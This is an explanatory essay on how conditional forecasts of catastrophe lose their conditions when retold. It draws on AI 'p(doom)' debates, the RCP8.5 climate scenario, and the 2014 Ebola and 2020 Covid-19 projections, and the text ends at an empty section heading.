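# Conditional and unconditional forecasts of catastrophe, and how the conditions get lost

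## What a conditional forecast says, and what changes when the condition is dropped

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome assuming that something else is true. An engineer might write, "If nobody repairs the spillway, there is a 40% chance that the dam fails within ten years." A headline might then run, "Engineer: 40% chance that dam fails within ten years." Dropping the condition changes the claim. The engineer may well expect the council to repair the spillway, in which case her overall estimate of the chance of failure is below 40%.

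Many forecasts of catastrophe are conditional, like the engineer's. Climate scientists calculate warming for a world that adopts no new policy, epidemiologists calculate deaths for a population that takes no precautions, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) put high odds on disaster if companies keep building AI with today's methods. Other people, and sometimes the forecasters, then repeat the figures as unconditional predictions.

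### The terms

Let D stand for the disaster and C for the condition, the assumption on which the forecast depends. The conditional forecast is P(D|C), the probability of D given C. The unconditional forecast is P(D), the forecaster's probability of the disaster averaged over all the ways the condition might turn out.

Every forecast depends on what the forecaster knows, so the word "unconditional" is slightly misleading. Faust and Leeper (2005) draw a usable distinction in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, a study of how central banks publish their expectations. A bank's unconditional forecast rests only on the information the bank has at the time. Its conditional forecast also assumes a future path for interest rates, often a constant one, whether or not the bank expects to follow that path.

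A conditional forecast therefore does not imply that C will happen. Someone can consistently hold that P(D|C) is 0.9 and P(C) is 0.01. The chance that C and D both happen is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%.

Readers also tend to hear "scenario", "projection" and "baseline" as "prediction". A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future, with or without a probability attached. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, states in its glossary, *Annex I* (2022), that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A projection is a model's output under a set of assumptions that, in the glossary's words, "may or may not be realised". A baseline is the scenario that analysts use for comparison, often one with no new policy. An older glossary, from IPCC (2014), describes baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions"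 that show how high emissions would go without further effort. The word "baseline" does not specify one set of assumptions, since the 2022 definition covers both a world with no climate policy at all and one with the policies that governments already have in place or plan to adopt.

According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely". Often the reader does this. *Introduction: The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts* describes how it happens in demography. Demographers claim to produce only projections, which are correct by definition unless there is an arithmetic error, because they only work out what follows from the chosen starting values and rates. The people who use the figures need forecasts, so they treat them as forecasts. The condition can be lost in this way without any misquotation.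 A town that plans its schools from a demographer's unaltered table is implicitly treating the assumptions behind it as true.

### The arithmetic

The law of total probability connects the two kinds of forecast:

P(D) = P(D|C) × P(C) + P(D|not C) × P(not C)

Each possibility counts in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the engineer thinks the council is as likely as not to leave the spillway alone, so that P(C) = 0.5. She puts the chance of failure at 0.4 without the repair and at 0.1 with it. Then

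P(D) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25

Her unconditional forecast is 25%, and the headline overstated it by 15 percentage points. If there are more than two possibilities, such as a full repair, a patch and no repair, the sum has one term for each.

Since P(C) and P(not C) add up to one, P(D) is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, and it always lies between them. No opinion about the council, however cynical or trusting, can take the engineer's overall figure above 40% or below 10%. Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error that comes from quoting P(D|C) as if it were P(D):

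P(D|C) − P(D) = P(not C) × [P(D|C) − P(D|not C)]

So the error is large only if the condition has a real chance of failing and makes a real difference to the outcome. The table keeps the engineer's 0.4 and 0.1 and varies only her view of the council.

| Chance that nobody repairs the spillway, P(C) | Overall chance of failure, P(D) | Error in the headline's 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.385 | 1.5 points |
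| 0.5 | 0.25 | 15 points |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 27 points |

If the council is hopeless, the headline is a fair summary, because the condition it drops is almost certain to hold. Nearly every forecast leaves out some conditions like this (that the country still exists, that the dam is where the map puts it), and leaving them out does no harm. If the council is diligent, however, the headline figure is about three times the engineer's own.

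Dropping a condition that describes a good case, rather than a bad one, makes a forecast sound too reassuring instead of too alarming. If she had published only the other half of her analysis, "if the council repairs the spillway, the chance of failure is 10%", a headline that dropped the condition would have made the dam sound much safer than she believes it is.

A reader who has only the conditional figure usually cannot work out the unconditional one. Even if the reader of the 40% figure also knows that P(C) is 0.5, P(D) could be anything from 0.2 to 0.7, because the figure for a repaired dam is missing. Faust and Leeper make the same point with a bus driver whose passenger asks how long the trip will take. She replies that at 60 miles an hour it takes 48 hours on average, with a negligible risk of collision, and that at 80 it takes 40 hours, allowing for delay from a 1% chance of a crash.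 Both statements are true and interesting, but the passenger still does not know when the bus will arrive. To work that out, he would need to know how the driver weighs time against safety, how the risk rises with speed and how long a crash would delay them, which is roughly what he was hoping to learn from her.

### Four kinds of condition

In the dam example, the condition is a council's decision. Other forecasts depend on other kinds of conditions, and judging their likelihood requires different knowledge.

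A conditional forecast assumes an event, typically the arrival of a technology. A person may think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would probably be disastrous, but doubt that anyone will build it this century. That person's conditional forecast of disaster is high, but their unconditional forecast for this century is low. In conversation, people easily confuse the two under the name "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post arguing against the term, lists several things a speaker might mean by it, including the chance of death soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) arrives, the chance of death soon after superintelligence arrives, and the chance of death within a set number of years, regardless of which technologies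 arrive.

A condition on policy assumes that nobody with the power to act does so, or that governments do no more than they have already promised. Baselines are usually conditions of this kind, and so is the one in the spillway example. Estimating P(C) then means forecasting politics, for which hydraulic engineers and climate modellers have no special training, so they have a legitimate reason to publish only P(D|C).

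Conditions on method assume that people will build something in a particular way, for instance with current techniques. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends separating the chance of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the chance of doom all things considered. The reasoning is that the first figure mostly measures how hard the technical problem is, while the second also depends on how competently people deal with it. One commenter on the post objected that developers will not build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first figure could greatly overestimate the risk. The commenter also expected that people would repeatedly mistake the conditional answer for a prediction of what will happen. The first figure is indeed a poor guide to what will happen, which is a reason to quote it with its condition, but it still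 bears on whether to go ahead with present techniques.

The last kind of condition is that people keep behaving as before. Unlike a condition on policy, it can fail without any authority deciding anything. For example, when a dangerous disease spreads, some people stay at home before any government tells them to. This condition is especially likely to fail in forecasts of catastrophe, because the worse and more visible the danger, the less likely it is that everyone ignores it. P(C) therefore tends to be smallest where P(D|C) is most frightening.

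A forecast can have several conditions, and a retelling can keep one and lose another. Suppose a forecast gives a 40% chance of disaster if superintelligence arrives by 2050 and governments do nothing about it. Suppose also that arrival by 2050 has a probability of 0.5, that inaction given arrival has a probability of 0.5, and that disaster cannot happen any other way. The unconditional forecast is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. A retelling that drops only the condition about governments, "If superintelligence arrives by 2050, there is a 40% chance of disaster", still looks careful because it contains an "if", but its correct figure is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

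### Changed outcomes and changed dates

Retelling a forecast can also change the event it predicts or the time frame. "The dam fails" can become "the dam kills people downstream", and "within ten years" can become "soon" or drop out. These errors are separate from losing the condition, and correcting one doesn't correct the others.

They also need different corrections. Restoring a lost condition requires P(C) and the forecast for the case where C is false. Correcting for a changed outcome requires knowing how often the first outcome leads to the second. If half of all dam failures of this kind kill someone, the engineer's 40% chance of failure becomes a 20% chance of a failure that kills someone, still assuming nobody makes the repair. Correcting for a changed date requires knowing how the risk builds up over time. If the unrepaired dam has the same chance of failing in each year that it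 is still standing, 40% over ten years corresponds to about 5% in a single year and 92% over fifty.

Both changes are easy to make when talking about AI. A commenter under the post on Yudkowsky complained that "P(doom)" lumps together four outcomes that, in the commenter's view, have quite different probabilities: AI takeover (AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them), human extinction from any cause, extinction caused by AI, and the loss of all value in the future. The date matters too. A reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum described people who think that current language models will never amount to AGI but that real AGI, once it comes, will be hard to control. Such people may give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030. Reporting either figure without its date misrepresents their view, even if every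 condition is kept.

### What the condition is for

The condition in a forecast is something that could be different. In the engineer's forecast it is the state of the spillway, and the gap of 30 percentage points between her two conditional figures is how much the repair would reduce the chance of failure, provided that the missing repair is a cause of the danger and not just a sign of a neglected dam. The unconditional 25% doesn't show the repair's effect. It would be the same if the dam had a 25% chance of failing whatever the council did, in which case the repair would be a waste of money. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, give this as one reason why officials have made so little use of forecasts. They point out that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20%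 chance learns little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask how the outlook changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. Demographers had reached a similar view two decades earlier. In *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting*, Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues (2004) argued that policy-makers need probabilities tied to scenarios to get proper answers to "what if" questions.

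In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen calls the "probability of doom" badly misleading because the outcome depends on choices people can still make. He grew frustrated with the phrase when he routinely heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own decisions didn't affect the number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, also dislikes the term and says one wants "action-conditional doom" instead. He would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction. Some readers found that question no clearer, since it doesn't specify whose policy is meant or how much risk can remain for extinction to count as prevented.

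The unconditional forecast is still useful. Faust and Leeper want central banks to publish it first and the conditional ones last, because a household about to fix its mortgage rate has no say over interest rates and needs the bank's best guess of where they are going. This is compatible with the case for conditional forecasts, because different users need different numbers. A family deciding whether to live below the dam cannot order the repair, so it needs the 25%, which already averages over what the council is likely to do. The council needs the 40% and the 10%, because it decides whether C happens and so has no need to estimate P(C). A councillor who reads the 25% as the town's fixed risk overlooks the effect of his own vote.

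Publishing a forecast can change the conditions it depends on. Sarma and colleagues recall that Moore's law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips and became a target that firms worked to meet, which helped make it true. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. If the engineer's 40% alarms the council into repairing the spillway and the dam holds, anyone who has forgotten the "if" will remember her forecast as a false alarm. Her forecast is also hard to judge afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the repair. Epidemiologists had the same difficulty with Ebola in 2014 and Covid-19 in 2020.

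## The RCP8.5 climate scenario and the label "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is a climate scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions roughly triple between 2000 and 2100. Energy modellers published it in 2011, and it became perhaps the most widely used scenario for a very hot century. The warming it projects depends on several conditions, including that no government adopts a climate policy. Scientists and journalists often called it "business as usual". That label conveyed only the condition about policy, and many readers took it to mean that the result was likely.

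### What the modellers assumed

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", a path over time for the concentrations of greenhouse gases and other substances that affect the climate. The 8.5 is the radiative forcing in 2100, the change people would have made to the Earth's energy balance by then, in watts per square metre. Some readers mistake the number for a temperature. In 2013, the IPCC projected that under RCP8.5 the world would be 4.3°C warmer than the pre-industrial level by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C, according to *Factcheck*, an article by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) for the climate news site Carbon Brief.

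The scenario in *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) assumes that world population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, and poor countries close little of the income gap with rich ones. It also assumes slow technological progress, with the energy needed per dollar of output falling by 0.5% a year, about half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. After a century at 0.5% a year, a dollar of output needs 61% of the original energy, compared with 37% at 1% a year.

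A large population that uses energy inefficiently needs a lot of it, and demand in the scenario almost triples. The modellers also assumed that renewables would get cheaper only slowly. Their model looks for the least costly energy system under the assumptions it receives, so it meets most of the demand with fossil fuels, and coal use rises almost tenfold. (Later authors put the rise at five or six and a half times, probably because they count from a later year. World coal use grew by nearly half in the decade before 2011.)

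A lack of climate policy is therefore not enough to produce a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre. With fewer people or better technology, forcing ends up much lower even without climate policy, as it did in most of the published no-policy scenarios. RCP8.5's forcing was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines published by then, although about 40 published scenarios reached a similar level. The group that assembled the pathways chose four to span the literature, and RCP8.5 was the highest. It chose an even number so that none would look like the middle one. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) quotes the group's statement that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of them.

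The 90th percentile is RCP8.5's rank among the scenarios that modellers had chosen to publish, not its probability, because modellers don't publish scenarios in proportion to how likely they think them. Later attempts to estimate a probability disagreed widely. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among the possible no-policy worlds, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first explicitly assumes no climate policy.

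### How a high case became the usual one

The confusion began because climate modellers needed emission scenarios by 2010 for an IPCC assessment due in 2013, which left too little time to develop a full new set of social and economic storylines first. The modellers therefore got the four pathways straight away, while other researchers worked on the storylines in parallel. These storylines, called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), were due before the assessment but came out in 2017, about five years late.

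In the meantime, people running climate models had little reason to examine the social and economic assumptions behind the pathways, because the models take concentrations of gases as inputs and don't use birth rates or coal prices. Glen Peters, research director at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Hausfather in 2019 that only "a vanishingly small number of modellers" in either field still understood why their colleagues had developed the two sets.

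Earlier scenario sets had consisted entirely of no-policy scenarios, which showed how widely such futures could vary. Of the four new pathways, only RCP8.5 came from a model run without climate policy. Most no-policy scenarios in the literature ended the century with carbon dioxide emissions close to those of RCP6.0, but the run behind RCP6.0 included policies to cut emissions. A researcher who wanted a no-policy scenario from the standard set therefore had to use RCP8.5, the most extreme of the four.

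Riahi and colleagues, who developed RCP8.5, used the phrase themselves in their 2011 paper, concluding that the scenario depicts "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was high among the many business-as-usual scenarios. According to the online magazine UnHerd, some readers thought they meant that high emissions were business as usual. The paper also calls RCP8.5 "a relatively conservative business as usual case", which a reader from another field could easily take for a cautious estimate. Riahi told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch researcher who has led much of the work on emission scenarios, told Hausfather that RCP8.5 "was never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario", which is consistent with the scenario's percentile but not with the wording of the 2011 paper.

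Researchers who study the effects of warming took up the pathway next. According to *RCP-8.5*, a University of Hamburg blog post on the dispute, most of their studies compare a high-emission world with a low-emission one, because the effect is easier to see when the two are far apart. It is natural to describe the first as what happens if people carry on as they are and the second as what happens if they act. Hausfather estimates that "hundreds of different papers" called RCP8.5 business as usual in the years after the 2013 assessment.

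By then the conditions could be lost without anyone misquoting a paper. If a paper projected crop losses "under business as usual", a press officer could copy the words exactly, and a reporter could fairly paraphrase them as what would happen unless the world cut its emissions. Neither would have had reason to mention the scenario's assumptions, such as a population of 12 billion or a tenfold rise in coal use, because the paper's own summary might not mention them.

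Comparing high and low pathways also misled people about the value of climate policy, because four separate teams had built the pathways on different assumptions about population, growth and technology as well as policy. Hausfather notes that the scientists who planned the pathways had warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three. Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, list such mismatched comparisons as a symptom of misuse and blame them partly on the conflicting demands of different academic disciplines.

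The 2011 paper itself included a sound comparison. Riahi and colleagues kept the population and economy of RCP8.5 and modelled emissions cuts from there. Lowering the forcing to 2.6 watts per square metre would require avoiding about 87% of the scenario's carbon dioxide emissions over the century, which they found technically possible, given massive changes to the energy system.

When the storylines arrived, the new top scenario, SSP5-8.5, reached the same forcing as RCP8.5 from nearly opposite assumptions. RCP8.5 assumed a poor and crowded world, whereas in SSP5-8.5 the economy grows very fast and world population peaks around 2050, then falls to roughly its present level by 2100. Both assume enormous coal use. Only one of the five storylines could produce emissions that high, and the middle-of-the-road one led to about 6.5 watts per square metre. Anyone who carried the label "business as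 usual" over from RCP8.5 to SSP5-8.5 was therefore applying it to a very different world.

### The objections

Critics first targeted the scenario's use of coal. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world has enough recoverable coal for the scenario, and judged such a return to coal "exceptionally unlikely". Hausfather and Peters brought the argument to more readers with a 2020 comment in *Nature*. They asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that it was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. In a May 2026 post, *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster recall another point from the comment, that the need to limit warming does not depend on a comparison with a 5°C world.

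In its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC likewise stated that high-end scenarios should not be presented as business as usual. It judged that they had become considerably less likely since its previous assessment, but did not rule them out. According to the IPCC's *Chapter 3*, the highest scenarios in the literature now require rapid long-term economic growth combined with climate policies that fail so widely that some recent trends reverse.

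*How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, ranks the continuing misuse of scenarios among the worst failures of scientific integrity this century. Hausfather calls it a breakdown in communication between energy modellers and climate modellers. This milder description fits the early years better, since the scenario's makers published their assumptions and showed how high it was compared with others in the literature. It fits the later years less well, because authors, reviewers and editors accepted the label for most of a decade although the information had been available since 2011.

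### What a high scenario is good for

Most critics of the label were willing to keep high scenarios. Temperature and rainfall vary naturally from year to year, and this variation can hide the effects of modest warming in a model run. Strong forcing makes those effects easier to detect. This helps particularly in attribution studies, which try to separate the human contribution to an event or trend from natural variability. RCP8.5 also resembled the top scenarios of earlier IPCC reports, so researchers could compare new models with old ones.

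Another defence of RCP8.5 is that a world with lower emissions could still end up with more forcing than those emissions suggest. As the planet warms, soils, forests and thawing permafrost can release carbon and add to the warming. The standard experiments largely excluded this feedback because every model had to use the same fixed concentrations of gases. When researchers gave models the emissions behind RCP8.5 instead, carbon dioxide was 44 parts per million higher on average, and forcing reached about 8.75 watts. That average increase of 0.25 watts is small beside the 2.5 watts that separate RCP8.5 from RCP6.0, so the feedbacks would have to be much stronger than average to bring a moderate emission path to 8.5 watts. Van Vuuren mentions methane from the tundra as one possibility, and adds that a climate more sensitive than expected could produce the temperatures of RCP8.5 with less forcing.

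Planners have their own reason to consider the high end. The damage from a sea wall that is too low may far exceed the cost of building it higher, so an engineer may sensibly design for a case she considers unlikely. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, where van Vuuren works, advised against any immediate change when the new global scenarios came out. According to PBL's *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026), the upper and lower bounds of the climate scenarios from the national weather institute, KNMI, remain possible and are still a robust basis for planning.

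RCP8.5 can serve all of these uses even if it is unlikely, but users need to know that it is a high case, which the phrase "business as usual" obscured.

### The replacement

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published in April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues describe seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, which will feed into the next IPCC assessment. They write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. They call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is not negligible.

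The new scenarios are named for their emissions, from Very Low to High. In the High scenario, countries roll back existing climate policies, and emissions are as high as the designers thought plausible. From preliminary runs, the designers expected the set to span about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C of warming in 2100. The final emissions data came out on 1 September, and Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran them through a simple climate model. He got 2.9°C for Medium, which freezes policies as they stood in 2025, and 3.3°C for High, with a 5–95% range of 2.6°C to 4.4°C. The upper end of the High range still includes the warming that the IPCC once projected for RCP8.5. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which oversees the modelling project, warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

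The set of seven scenarios no longer includes baselines without any climate policy, which were the obvious candidates for the label "business as usual". People could easily apply the label to the Medium scenario instead, but the designers state that nobody should consider Medium the "most likely" scenario, and they attach no probabilities to any of the seven.

The modellers make an easily overlooked assumption in every scenario in the new set, that climate change does no damage to the economy or the population. They do so because other researchers will use the results to calculate the damage afterwards. Van Vuuren and colleagues call their judgments of plausibility subjective and say they hold only under this assumption. It matters most for the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest, because a world that warmed by more than 3°C might be too damaged to keep emitting as much as the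 scenario requires.

### The "admission" of 2026

On 16 May 2026, President Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG". McSweeney and colleagues tracked the press coverage. *The New York Post* claimed that the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its framework of scenarios, and *The Australian* wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts". The Post Millennial said in a headline that the UN had admitted extreme "predictions" were implausible. A weather site used the headline *Scientists rule out the most frightening forecast* for an article which explained that the scenarios do not amount to a single prediction.

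Some of this coverage credited the wrong organisation. Fox News, for example, said the scenario was developed under the IPCC. The IPCC replied that it runs no models and does not own the scenarios it assesses. Researchers coordinated by the World Climate Research Programme had designed the new set of scenarios. The mistake is understandable, because the IPCC asked researchers for new scenarios in the 2000s and then used results from RCP8.5 in its own reports.

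Turning a scenario into a forecast was the more consequential change, because people who take a scenario for a forecast will think it has failed when its makers retire it. The headline of GB News' *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable* depends on reading RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, but the article quotes a 2020 comment by Hausfather and Peters that objected to that reading. They complained that experts, policymakers and the media had widely used RCP8.5 "as a likely 'business as usual' outcome". The Trump administration had also described the scenario more accurately a year earlier, in an executive order of May 2025 that called RCP8.5 a worst case and cited scientists' warnings that it was misleading to present it as likely.

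Science Feedback replied in its fact-check *What is RCP8.5?* that RCP8.5 is a "what if" scenario and so cannot be right or wrong. That is a fair defence of the scenario, but not of any scientist who told the public that the world was heading for RCP8.5, because that was a prediction, and a poor one. The 2026 revision did not change the conditional projection, which is what scientists expect to happen if emissions triple. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC now assesses the risks at any given level of warming as more severe than it did before.

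### Why the outlook improved

Two explanations of the lower outlook circulated in 2026. One is that RCP8.5 was always unlikely, so retiring it corrects a mistake and is not evidence of progress. The other is that cheap clean energy and climate policy moved the world off a path it might have followed. Hausfather and colleagues argue that both are true and estimate how much each contributes.

By their calculation, RCP8.5 leads to 1.7°C more warming in 2100 than the preliminary version of the Medium scenario, which leads to 2.8°C. But RCP8.5 was at the top of the no-policy range, so it is the wrong baseline for measuring how far projected warming has fallen. The no-policy baselines in the database for the IPCC's 2022 report average about 3.5°C. They attribute the 0.7°C difference between that average and the Medium scenario to policy and technology. The remaining 1.0°C is the difference between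 an extreme baseline and an average one, and nobody had good reason to expect that extra warming.

They acknowledge that the split is rough, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the change. The average of published scenarios is also only a stand-in for a best guess. Some no-policy baselines had emissions as low as RCP4.5, and if the world was heading there, policy and technology have achieved little. But 0.7°C could also be an underestimate, because the database dates from 2022 and some of its baselines already include falls in the cost of clean energy since 2011. The result is similar in a separate series from Climate Action Tracker, which projects warming from governments' actual policies and lowered its figure from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

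Van Vuuren and Chris Smith, who both co-wrote the new design, made remarks to Carbon Brief that can both be right, although they sound contradictory. Van Vuuren said of RCP8.5, "It's never been a likely outcome." Smith, of the institute in Austria where modellers built RCP8.5, said that it was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". An outcome can be unlikely without being negligible. Global carbon dioxide emissions grew by 30% in the decade before 2011 and roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Then growth flattened, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5. The chance of following RCP8.5 could therefore have been small in 2011 and negligible by 2026.

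Dividing the 0.7°C between policy and technology is much harder, because each drove the other. Hausfather and colleagues give the example of solar power. American laboratories did the early research, German and Japanese subsidies paid for the first large-scale use, and Chinese investment pushed the price down further. Once panels are cheap, they stay cheap even if a government abandons its climate policy. A rollback today would therefore not bring back the coal-heavy future of RCP8.5, and the conditional forecast for a world with weak climate policy has come down. The High scenario, at about 3.3°C, is now the most warming its designers consider plausible, whereas in the late 2010s that much warming was roughly the middle of the no-policy range.

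## Epidemic projections for a world that does nothing: Ebola in 2014 and Covid-19 in 2020

The world took about a decade to move off the path of RCP8.5, but the condition of an epidemic forecast can fail within weeks, because frightened people avoid each other and governments can close schools in a day. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million cases of Ebola in Liberia and Sierra Leone if nobody did anything more about it. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London projected 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public reacted. Both teams stated the condition and thought it unlikely to hold, but people later cited both figures as failed predictions.

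### The Ebola projection

By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,685 cases in West Africa. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, built a spreadsheet model of the epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The model sorts patients into three groups: in hospital, at home or in the community with precautions such as safe burial, and at home without effective isolation. Patients in the first two groups each infect fewer than one other person on average, so the epidemic shrinks once enough patients are in those groups.

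At the time, cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. The modellers extended that trend to 20 January 2015 "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior" and got 550,000 reported cases. They estimated that only one case in 2.5 was reported, so they multiplied by 2.5 to get a total of 1.4 million cases.

The same model gave 8,000 reported cases for 30 September, so the projection requires cases to double about six more times in 112 days, or once every 18 days. If each doubling had taken 25 days instead, the January figure would have been about 180,000, so a modest slowdown removes most of the projected cases. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that three months might be a more suitable limit for such projections, though theirs ran almost five months past their last data.

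They also modelled the effects of action. If about 70% of patients were in hospital or under precautions by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. If hospitals began taking in a growing share of patients on 23 September, new reported cases would peak at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178 a day, and starting two months later would result in 10,184 a day on the last day of the model, when cases had not yet peaked. In the abstract, the modellers left out both January figures and wrote that the higher projections "become very unlikely" as governments carry out the measures they had just promised.

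By mid-January, the WHO had counted about 21,200 cases in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea, according to Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*. The fair comparison is with the projected 550,000 reported cases, which is 26 times as many. The projection of 1.4 million is 66 times the official count, but it includes unreported cases.

### How 1.4 million became a failed prediction

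The CDC's announcement, which Infection Control Today reprinted, gave "a range of between 550,000 and 1.4 million cases". Sheridan (2014) reported the same range for the news agency AFP. Both ends of the range assumed that nobody took further action, and they differed only in whether they included unreported cases, but a reader would naturally take the lower end for the best case. The CDC did explain later in the announcement that the figures left out the American relief effort and did not reflect current conditions.

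The New York Times first published its 2014 article on the CDC's Ebola projections under the headline "Ebola Cases Could Reach 1.4 Million in 4 Months, C.D.C. Estimates", which didn't mention a condition. About five hours later, the editors changed it to "C.D.C. Projects Best and Worst Outcomes for Ebola". In the article, the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, said his gut feeling was that current efforts would keep the worst case from happening. So on the day the CDC published its conditional forecast, its director already thought the condition was unlikely to hold.

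"Worst case" was a poor substitute for "if nothing changes". It suggests an upper limit, but Bryan Lewis, who modelled the epidemic at Virginia Tech, told the newspaper that putting newer data into the CDC's model made the large numbers even larger. The label also leaves out the fact that the numbers depend on what people do.

In early November, *Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014) reported in *Nature* that new cases in Liberia seemed to be levelling off. Two weeks later Frieden said publicly that the summer's projections would not come true. Stobbe (2014) reported the remark under the headline *US official drops worst-case Ebola estimate*, which suggests that Frieden had withdrawn the estimate. Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models* began by saying that the CDC had "predicted" up to 1.4 million infections, though it later explained the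 assumption. Popular Science asked what had happened to the 1.4 million infections that the CDC "forecasted". Martin Meltzer, who led the modelling, explained the condition to the magazine and added, "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong." He meant that he had hoped the condition would not hold, but by calling that "wrong" he accepted his critics' description of the forecast.

The CDC wanted its projection's condition, that the world would do nothing, to prove false. In CDC's *Questions and Answers*, published with the projection, officials called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". Like the engineer's warning about the dam, theirs would succeed if it led people to prevent the disaster. Publication lowers P(C), the probability that nobody acts, but doesn't change P(D|C), the probability of disaster if nobody acts, so the conditional forecast can still be correct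 when the disaster doesn't happen. For an unconditional forecast, forecasters have to guess how the public will respond to it, and the forecast can be wrong if they misjudge that response.

It is harder to show that this warning worked. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, credit the projection with helping to stimulate "a massive global response", but both worked for the agency that made it. President Obama had promised 3,000 troops and 17 hospitals the week before the projection came out, so its publication cannot have prompted that promise, though officials may have seen the results early.

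### Report 9

Imperial published its projection on 16 March 2020 in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9. The team simulated individual people who meet at home, at school, at work and in the community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

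Imperial College London's Report 9, published in March 2020, introduced its main result with the condition that it assumed the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Under that condition, it projected that the virus would infect 81% of the population and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. A rough calculation for Great Britain gives a similar figure, since 81% of 65 million people is about 53 million, and a 0.9% fatality rate among them would mean about 470,000 deaths. The projection was not strictly a worst case, because it left out extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

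Most of the report is about two other kinds of policy. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping it, while suppression reduces the average number of people each infected person infects to below one, so that case numbers fall. The table shows the British results. The suppression figures cover two years, and each range reflects how early the government reacts to rising numbers in intensive care.

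| Assumed response | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| None, by government or public | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, distancing for everyone, closed schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 |
| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700–39,000 |

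For the United States, the projection with mitigation was 1.1 to 1.2 million deaths. Even the best mitigation package would have left Britain with eight times as many intensive care patients as it could treat. Ferguson and colleagues called this perhaps their most significant conclusion and recommended suppression.

Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. Over the next two years it had further lockdowns, more infectious variants and, from December 2020, vaccines, so none of the rows describes what happened. By March 2022 the United Kingdom's official count of deaths within 28 days of a positive test was above 160,000, and the American count of Covid-19 deaths was approaching a million. The closeness of the American total to the mitigation figure does little to confirm the model, because the United States did not follow that policy and vaccinated most adults partway through.

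### The supposed retraction

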